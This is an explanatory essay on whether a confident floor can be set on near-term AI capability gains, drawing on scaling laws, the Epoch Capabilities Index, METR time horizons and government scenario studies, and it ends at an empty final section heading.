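# Can a lower bound be set on near-term AI progress?

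## What would a lower bound on AI progress be?

A lower bound, or floor, on AI progress is a statement that some measure of AI capability will, with a stated probability, reach at least a certain value by a certain date. It describes how little AI could improve over the next few years, while most public debate is about how much it could improve and how soon. Businesses planning their hiring, regulators drafting rules and investors financing data centers all need a floor because they have to prepare for at least that much progress. If it is set too high, they end up with rules and buildings for systems that never arrive, while setting it too low leaves them unprepared for systems they had good reason to expect.

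### How developers make and improve a model

AI here means large language models and the software agents that developers build on them. Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Fitted formulas called scaling laws relate the quality of the model's predictions to its size, its training data and its compute (the amount of calculation used to train it).

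In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good scores. This works best where software can do the checking, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, an example in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL recipe with long, "log-linear" improvement, which means roughly that multiplying the effort by the same factor again produces the same further gain.

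A developer can also spend more inference compute, which is the compute used when people run the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented a system that answers easy questions quickly and thinks longer about hard ones, plus a version with extended reasoning for Pro subscribers. Finally, algorithmic progress means better methods and data that reach the same capability with less compute. For example, in September 2026 the company Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about 50 times less compute, for around half a million dollars (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026).

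Progress can come from any of these sources, so finished models can keep improving even if one source stalls. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that its gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

### Three yardsticks

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the fourth. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one twentieth gives 3.0. The model's loss is the average over all tokens.

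*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% on the correct token. Mowshowitz points out that the measure covers pretraining only, and that scores are hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

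The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, the standard tests for models, into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that built it, notes that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. Many models have results on several of the same tests, so Epoch AI can estimate how hard each test is and give higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164.

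METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

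METR's David Rein gave examples of the tasks in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out which of several files probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words are scrambled takes about eight hours. The horizon uses these human times as a measure of difficulty. AI agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

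The time horizon is a rough measure. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and reports horizons for operating a computer by sight that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for models than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

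### The four parts of a floor

A usable lower bound specifies a measure, a date, a confidence level and the conditions under which it holds. A made-up example would be that, barring a major war or a deliberate pause in development, there is a 90% probability that the best publicly available model will score at least 175 on the ECI at the end of 2027.

The same number would be a bold forecast for March 2027 and a timid one for 2032. If the forecaster wants 99% confidence instead of 90%, the number has to be lower, perhaps little more than today's best score, because the floor must hold even after a setback that had a one-in-fifty chance of happening.

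The conditions matter more than they seem to. If the forecaster sees a 10% chance of a war or a pause, and assumes that either would keep the best model below 175, then removing the "barring" clause lowers the confidence from 90% to 81%. A pause is a real possibility. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly to prepare for "future pacing efforts", meaning agreements among developers to limit the speed of progress.

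The choice of measure affects the claim most. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the nine points between GPT-6 Astra's 166 and the target of 175 would make the horizon about three and a half times as long, but nothing guarantees that the rate will stay the same. A lower bound stated in terms of pretraining loss could also fail even if the one stated in ECI points held. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

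The measure also has to still work on the forecast's date. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test that is nearly saturated today may not be able to settle the question in 2028.

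People who propose lower bounds often leave out some of the parts. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow scenario running to 2035 and calls it "a lower bound on AI progress". It explicitly assumes no catastrophe, war or deliberate pause, but instead of giving a probability, it says only that this was the slowest path for which the author could make a good argument. In the scenario, problems that take people more than a few hours prove especially difficult for AI. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. AI has therefore exceeded the lower bound on that point, but the forecast is hard to grade without a stated probability. It was reasonably cautious if the author meant a one-in-a-hundred worst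 case, but probably too pessimistic if the author meant something nearer one in four.

### Claims that are easy to mistake for a floor

A lower bound on the level of capability is a much weaker claim than a lower bound on further gains, which are the subject of most of the serious disagreement. The best score is already 166 or above, so the claim that it will be at least 160 at the end of 2027 requires no further progress. The claim that it will be at least five points higher than today does require progress, and would be false if the best systems stopped improving or nearly so.

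A floor is a low percentile of a forecast, not a guarantee, so someone who offers a 90% floor should expect to miss one time in ten. If a forecaster sets a separate 90% floor for each of three years and the years are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 73%. In practice the years would not be independent, since a collapse in funding or a shortage of chips in one year would probably continue into the next.

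High test scores don't show that a model can do ordinary work, and people may not use all that a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from the usage data. METR warns against taking an 8-hour horizon to mean that AI can automate jobs, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most work and a person doing them starts with about as much context as a new hire.

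Economic use of AI depends on habit, regulation and entrenched interests as well as on what the models can do. It could lag for years while capability climbs, or keep growing for years after capability stalls, as firms make fuller use of the models they already have. A forecast of AI revenue or job losses therefore cannot serve as a lower bound on capability.

The least progress possible, which is the slow end of a forecast, differs, too, from the earliest date a milestone could come, which is the fast end. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* also describes a fast scenario, and says it is hard to imagine AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. Someone could be certain that such AI won't arrive by then and still have no idea whether models will improve at all in 2027. Nor would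 being certain of steady improvement require a view on when AI will do most human work.

### The trivial floor

AI will very probably be able to do next year what it can do today. A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone who keeps a copy and has the chips to run it will get the same performance in 2028 as in 2026. Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, nobody can recall all the copies. The lower bound on the level of AI capability is therefore about today's best score, with very high confidence.

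There are exceptions. Companies retire old models from their services, and the replacement may do worse at some narrow task even if it is better overall. A government or a developer can restrict a strong model to a few users, or the developer may not release it. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that, as Mowshowitz notes, is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. This is why the invented floor above specifies the best *publicly available* model, which could get worse in a year when the best existing model did not. A model's score may also shift slightly even though the model has not changed, because Epoch AI refits the whole ECI as results come in.

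### Three positions on further gains

Some people think the trends are steady enough to support a lower bound well above the trivial one. METR's time horizons had grown exponentially for roughly five years when Rein called the trend "extremely robust" in the AXRP interview. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up around the time reasoning models arrived and the leading companies turned to RL. On this view, a trend that has continued through a change of methods is unlikely to stop abruptly within a year or two, whatever happens later.

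Others expect progress to stall, for reasons that include a shortage of good training data, the rising cost of larger models, and the difficulty of extending RL beyond tasks with checkable answers. A stall is different from a slowdown, which is a much more common prediction. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027 as RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. But even threefold growth doubles the horizon about every seven and a half months, so a forecaster could accept that slowdown and still set a high lower bound.

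The remaining position is that nobody can confidently set a floor on gains. People who hold it don't have to expect a stall, and some may think very fast progress is the most likely outcome. They claim that nobody knows enough about why scaling has worked to say how long it, or whatever succeeds it, will keep working. In the same interview, Rein allowed for something like this when he said there were "big questions" about how well the trend would continue. If this position is right, a run of good years is weaker evidence for a floor than it looks, because the same run could also come just before a stall.

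## Why do some hold that no confident floor can be set?

The argument against any confident floor on further gains runs like this:

1. Scaling laws summarize what researchers have observed so far. No theory guarantees that they will hold for larger models.
2. Even if they hold, what they predict is loss, and lower loss doesn't translate reliably into useful ability.
3. Recent gains came from a succession of different sources, and nobody can promise the next one.
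4. Progress uses up money, chips, electricity and data, and the supply of any of these could fail.
5. Therefore nobody can exclude a stall within the next few years.

Each premise counters a different reason for thinking progress is guaranteed. The third, for example, is meant to answer someone who concedes that pretraining could stop producing gains but argues that a new method would take over.

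### How well the premises hold up

The claim about scaling laws is the least controversial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", even though the pattern has held over a millionfold range of model sizes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) adds that theorists have partly explained why the laws work, but that their explanations don't guarantee practically useful gains from further scaling.

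The usual example of the gap between loss and usefulness is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI discontinued it although its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. On LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one, users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, which cost one fifteenth as much per output token. But GPT-4.5 scored substantially higher than earlier models on a range of benchmarks, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that a model's tone can sway users' votes. So the example shows that a model can follow the scaling laws and still disappoint as a product, but not that ability had stopped rising. Ability can also jump more than the loss would suggest, as when models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

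Hobbs and colleagues attribute most of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to larger models, more compute and more data. In 2024 and 2025, developers added reinforcement learning for reasoning and used more inference compute. Progress from reasoning training may have a limit too. Developers were increasing the compute for it about tenfold a year, while the total compute available for training was growing about fourfold a year. At those rates, the compute used for reasoning training would reach the total available sometime in 2026.

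On the other hand, progress has depended less on rare breakthroughs than the premise suggests. The best-known breakthrough from 2012 to 2023 is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for more than a tenth of the gains in algorithmic efficiency over that period, with the rest coming from many other innovations. If most progress comes from accumulating improvements, missing any one of them matters less.

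The premise about inputs is true, but it mostly concerns money. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They think chips and energy probably won't stop the growth of training runs before 2030, but companies may cut spending sharply if the revenue doesn't come. A forecaster can make continued funding a condition of the floor, but the floor then doesn't apply if funding falls, which is the case that worries investors most.

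### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues give the fullest statement of the conclusion in an official publication. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, published their work in February 2026 as a working paper, which doesn't represent its official views. They reviewed the literature and interviewed nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They also extrapolated trends in time horizons, using evidence up to October 2025, and a wider OECD expert group reviewed the results.

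They describe four scenarios for 2030. The software extrapolations start at GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and double it every seven months.

| Scenario | What happens to the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 (50% success) | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
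| Progress continues | It keeps doubling at the current rate | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Each day in the table is a full 24 hours of human work, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. "2 days" is therefore more than a normal working week. The stall scenario still includes one more doubling, which would have taken about six months on the existing trend.

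In the stall scenario, progress levels off soon after 2025. Larger models and more reasoning training might stop producing gains, or public caution, government policy or a collapse in investment might hold progress back. The systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though developers have made them easier to use and built them into more products.

Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios, and conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". But their paper isn't neutral between them. The specialists they asked about 2030 gave answers that matched the two middle scenarios, although some also found a halt plausible. In weighing the case against a stall, Hobbs and colleagues also write that scaling and reasoning training are "still likely to deliver at least some incremental improvement". "Likely" implies better than even odds,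 so anyone who accepts that sentence has already set a floor on further gains, though a very low one.

### Where other assessments differ

Bengio and colleagues also consider a plateau plausible by 2030, and report little agreement among experts about which path is most likely. Although over 100 experts contributed to their report, it adds only limited independent support to the OECD paper, because it takes its four scenarios from that paper and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine specialists the OECD team interviewed.

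Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reached a similar view by a different argument in *From AGI to ASI*, which is mainly about how AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence. They think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach might equally reach its "natural" limits by then. They list seven possible bottlenecks, ranging from a shortage of training data to a deliberate slowdown, and match each with something that could counteract it. For instance, a shortage of human-written text might matter less if models can generate good training data themselves. They can't say, for any of the seven, whether it would halt progress for years or only slow it.

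Genewein and colleagues also argue, as the OECD paper does not, that even if the best models stopped improving, the cost of running them would keep falling. They estimate that the underlying compute cost falls fourfold or more a year, which would bring a workload that costs $1 billion today down to about $250,000 in six years. Many more people could then afford what only the richest companies can do now. This is a lower bound on access rather than on capability, and it relies on extrapolated trends in hardware and efficiency, so a determined skeptic could reject it as well.

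In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the American research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. They consider the methods immature, partly because none of these forecasts has come due yet, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are. They advise governments to use the forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. However, they consider the regularity of scaling laws one of the few inputs with real predictive value, along with trends in compute and the size of investments. Bengio and colleagues cite the same regularity as a reason for caution, but the two views are compatible because an unproven pattern can still be good evidence about what happens next.

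The British government's scenarios differ most from the OECD's. The UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, and progress doesn't stall in any of its five scenarios. The office rates capability in each from 1 to 5, and even a 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". In the two slowest scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. One slows because of scarce compute, scarce data and the limitations of current model designs, and the other because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains.

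The British team had about eight more months of evidence, which may be why it left out a stall. It may also have wanted scenarios that test government policy, which a world where AI stays as it is would not do much. The omission is therefore weak evidence that a stall is improbable. The office makes a stronger claim in its first key finding, where it states outright that AI capabilities will continue to increase. But it put the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of the work, so this floor on further gains has no confidence level.

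### What "cannot be excluded" leaves open

The conclusion that a stall cannot be excluded is true whether the probability of a stall is 1% or 40%, but a forecaster's ability to set a floor depends on that probability. If the chance of a stall by 2028 is 1%, a forecaster can set a floor on gains at 90% confidence with plenty of room for other disappointments, but if it is 40%, the forecaster cannot set one even at 80% confidence.

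The conclusion thus rules out only a guarantee of further progress, which hardly anyone offers. To rule out a floor held with 90% confidence, the argument would have to show that the chance of a stall is above 10%, and none of its premises contains a number. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, for instance, gives a 5% probability to a plateau with only marginal improvement. A forecaster who shared that estimate could accept all four premises and still set a modest floor on gains with 90% confidence.

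Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody knows the probability itself, so putting 5% or 40% on a stall is false precision. The Government Office for Science takes a similar view on method. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, and thinks that calculating probabilities cannot resolve the latter.

This is a better argument, but it is hard to act on, because regulators and companies make decisions that depend on how likely a stall is, even if they never state a probability. A regulator who makes no preparations for more capable models is acting as if a stall were very likely, while a company that borrows billions for a data center is acting as if it were very unlikely. Forecasters have also estimated the probability of equally unfamiliar events at the other extreme, where progress is unusually fast. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that asked for the probability that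 AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The gap is large, more than a factor of two, but by either estimate the event is neither certain nor negligible.

If nobody understands why scaling works well enough to promise that it will continue, nobody can rule out faster progress either. Hobbs and colleagues could not discount their fastest scenario, whose date is very sensitive to the assumptions. It would arrive in 2034 if each doubling of the time horizon came 3% faster than the last, but in 2027 if each came 30% faster. Genewein and colleagues also say that acceleration cannot be ruled out, particularly if AI systems take over more of the research that improves them. These premises are a reason to plan for a wide range of outcomes,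 not to conclude that AI will probably disappoint.

### The stall scenario, one year on

The OECD's stall scenario is specific enough to check against later events. In it, the best systems of 2030 complete software tasks that take a person 4 hours. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's time horizon for the best models had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenario. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Even if that estimate is too high by a factor of two, the models of 2026 are at five times the stall scenario's level for 2030. The full 40 hours is not far below the 48 in the "progress slows" scenario.

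Software progress over this period was faster than in any of the four scenarios. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives a horizon of about 10 hours by November 2026, and the rule for accelerating progress gives less than 15 hours.

The written description of the stall scenario is also partly out of date. Its AI systems manage some university-level mathematics, struggle with novel problems and lose coherence on long tasks. Genewein and colleagues list several things that AI had done by the time of their paper's latest revision. For example, it had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It had also translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Other parts of the description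 still fit. The scenario's systems largely cannot learn new skills once they are in use, and Genewein and colleagues still count continual learning and robust planning among the clear limitations of today's models.

The floor on capability in software and mathematics has therefore risen a long way. In October 2025, someone who accepted every premise of the argument could have been confident only that the models of 2030 would handle software tasks of about two hours, because GPT-5 already did. That person can now be confident that they will handle tasks of about 40 hours. If progress stopped tomorrow, governments and businesses would still have to prepare for systems well beyond those in the OECD's stall scenario.

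Someone who holds that no confident floor can be set would have had to say in October 2025 that no further improvement in the best models was certain. The time horizon then grew about seventeenfold, but they would have to say the same today, because scaling laws still lack a proof and funding could still run out. They would also have to say it after another seventeenfold increase. This makes the argument very hard to refute, but it also means the argument can't be used to judge whether a stall has become more or less likely.

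## How far can scaling laws be trusted beyond the data they were fitted to?

Nobody has proved that scaling laws must hold for larger models, but the laws produce exact numbers. A forecaster can therefore calculate the lower bound they imply and look for what could make that bound wrong.

### The formula and its history

The standard scaling law predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of data it learns from:

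loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having limited data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, and any loss above E is called the reducible loss. E is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "I really like" can be continued in many sensible ways.

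*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces formulas of this type back to 1994, when Cortes and colleagues related a neural network's error to the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues made scaling laws famous in 2020 by showing that the same kind of curve relates loss to training compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the five constants in the formula. Kaplan's team had recommended using most of a larger compute budget for a bigger model, but Hoffmann's team found that the model and the data should grow at the same rate. They applied this finding to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens of data per parameter.

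The constants published by Hoffmann's team turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the lead authors on Hoffmann's paper later confirmed. Hoffmann's paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its error margins were also far too narrow, since margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs.

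| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| a (exponent for model size) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| b (exponent for data) | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and still confirmed its guidance on balancing model size and data. But the fitting remains somewhat arbitrary. The usual procedure tries 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the choice of those values "entirely heuristic".

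### What ten times the compute should buy

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size (N) times training data (D). If Hoffmann's published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 are right, the best use of ten times as much compute is to make the model about 2.8 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much data. This divides the size penalty by 2.8^0.34 and the data penalty by 3.5^0.28, both about 1.42, which removes about 30% of the reducible loss. With the corrected exponents, the reduction is about 34%.

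On the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total loss to about 1.92, a much smaller proportional drop than in the reducible loss. This would raise the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%.

If the law held, it would set a floor on progress. Anyone who trained with ten times Chinchilla's compute, as efficiently and on the same kind of text, would reach a loss of 1.92 or lower. This loss is measured per token on one particular body of text, so it can't be compared with the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic measure on their own data.

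The formula also has no term for time. Hobbs and colleagues report that training compute grows fourfold each year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Better methods would reduce the loss further for the same compute, so ignoring them makes the lower bound more cautious.

### A fit can't show a break beyond its data

Two fits to the same experiments can give increasingly different predictions at larger scales, even if the scaling law continues to hold. At 10^26 operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, Hoffmann's constants predict a loss of 1.79 and the corrected ones predict 1.88. Under the corrected fit, no amount of compute would reach 1.79, because the loss can't fall below E, which is estimated at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. A loss of 1.8 would have looked like a safe lower bound on progress in 2022, but by 2024 it would have looked impossible to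 reach. Companies now work at about this scale. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

A break in the law would be worse. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that allows for breaks, meaning points where the slope of the curve changes. With one break, and written for loss and compute, it is:

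loss = E + K·C^(−s) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−t·f)

C is compute, K is a constant and s is the slope before the break. The break comes when compute reaches d. The slope then changes by t, and f sets how gradual the change is. Without the long bracket, the formula is an ordinary scaling law.

Nobody can see a sharp break coming because when C is far below d, the compute where the break comes, C/d is close to zero and the bracket is close to 1, so d and t have almost no effect on the data. Suppose the slope is 0.15, about what Hoffmann's exponents imply, and extra compute achieves nothing after a fairly sharp break (f = 0.25). At a tenth of d, the break raises the reducible loss by less than 0.001%. At ten times d, the reducible loss is 41% higher than the ordinary law predicts. A more gradual break (f = 1) would raise it by 1.4% at a tenth of d, or about 0.002 for a model like Chinchilla, which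 researchers could easily mistake for noise.

Caballero and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to smaller runs and checking its predictions against larger, held-out runs. It extrapolated best of five formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. This is good evidence that breaks are common enough to be worth modeling, at least in task performance. It doesn't show that a break can be predicted when the smaller runs contain no sign of it, and the best of five extrapolations may still be poor. Breaks can also be upward, as when a model's arithmetic suddenly improves.

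Theory provides only a little support for extrapolating scaling laws. One family of explanations assumes that text contains a vast number of patterns, from very common to very rare, and that larger models learn them roughly in order of frequency. If the frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too. These explanations make it less likely that scaling laws are a coincidence, and they imply that loss will keep falling as long as the assumptions hold. But a developer can't use them to determine whether the assumptions still hold for next year's data, which may include much more text written by AI, or whether the rare patterns are worth learning.

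### Lower loss is not the same as more ability

Even if the law holds for another tenfold increase in compute, knowing that the loss will be 1.92 doesn't help a school or a hospital unless someone can say what a model with that loss will be able to do.

Test scores are hard to forecast partly because they don't rise steadily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve as the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty changes. On a typical curve, one unit of extra ability might raise a weak model's score from 2% to 5% and a stronger model's from 50% to 73%. Forecasting is especially hard before the steep part of the curve, when the scores show little except that the models are failing.

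Their method fits most benchmarks fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. But it estimates each model's ability from the same scores it then explains. The result therefore shows that a single number summarizes a model's performance well, not that the number can be predicted from loss or compute before the model exists.

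GPT-4.5 let outsiders try something closer to that. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates how benchmark performance rises with pretraining compute, then uses that trend to predict GPT-4.5's performance from its compute. A second method, which starts from GPT-4 and assumes that efficiency improves fourfold a year, gives very similar predictions. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), which seems to describe the same test, reports that GPT-4.5 performed roughly as expected, a little better in some areas and a little worse in others. This is encouraging for scaling laws, but the test covered only one model and was done after OpenAI had released it.

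Later training causes a bigger problem. In December 2026 Anthropic put OpenAI's published losses beside scores on its own internal version of the ECI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures, and Epoch AI's public scores are close to Anthropic's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
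| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. That gap is larger than the public ECI's rise from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to RL. Some of it probably came from inference compute, since o3, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before it answers. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

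GPT-4.5 is the fairer comparison with GPT-4o for judging pretraining, because neither model had reasoning training. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher, so lower loss does seem to improve ability when the rest of the training is similar. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

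Kaplan also writes, as Faisal quotes, that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities". Once a model has reached a given loss, RL can add a lot of ability, so a forecast from loss alone will usually be too low. But converting a future loss into a future score can make the forecast too high. A forecaster who started from o3, knew in advance that GPT-6.2 Astra would have a loss of 0.761, and applied the rate at which scores rose as loss fell between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have predicted a score of about 199 on Anthropic's index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, even though it also had the benefit of newer RL methods.

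That exchange rate comes from only two models. A longer record would give a better estimate, but the rate doesn't look stable. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, and according to 机器之心, their analysis shows no comparable acceleration in the ECI. Loss also can't be used to predict which abilities will arrive. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

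### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning and inference compute

Much recent progress came after pretraining, so a forecaster would like similar laws for RL and inference compute. The pretraining law can't substitute for them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has found that letting a model reason step by step doesn't reduce its perplexity, so the loss doesn't reflect the gains from that reasoning.

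*How Well Does RL Scale?* analyzes the best-known public evidence, a pair of charts for an early reasoning model. The charts plot scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, against inference compute and RL compute on a logarithmic scale, and the scores in each lie close to a straight line. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, and Anthropic's first reasoning model improved at almost the same rate. The line for RL was only half as steep, so if it continued, a developer would need about 10,000 times as much RL compute to get the same gain.

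These straight lines can't continue for long, because no score can pass 100%. Each is presumably the middle of an S-curve, and the slope on one benchmark is weak evidence of the slope on a harder one. Microsoft AI's log-linear RL results have the same limitation. Caballero and colleagues had already fitted their broken law to RL in 2022, so a suitable formula exists, but they did this two years before the first reasoning models.

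RL scaling also has a much shorter record than pretraining. Researchers have checked the pretraining law over a millionfold range of model sizes, and its precursors date from 1994. Reasoning models date from September 2024, and the two charts cover about a hundredfold range of compute. RL also lacks a fixed measure comparable to loss on a set text. Its results depend on which problems a developer trains on and how well the software checks the answers. Anthropic alone uses thousands of training environments, which supply these problems and checks. A law fitted to one set of environments may not hold for the next, even if the developer's method stays the same.

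### The floor that scaling laws can support

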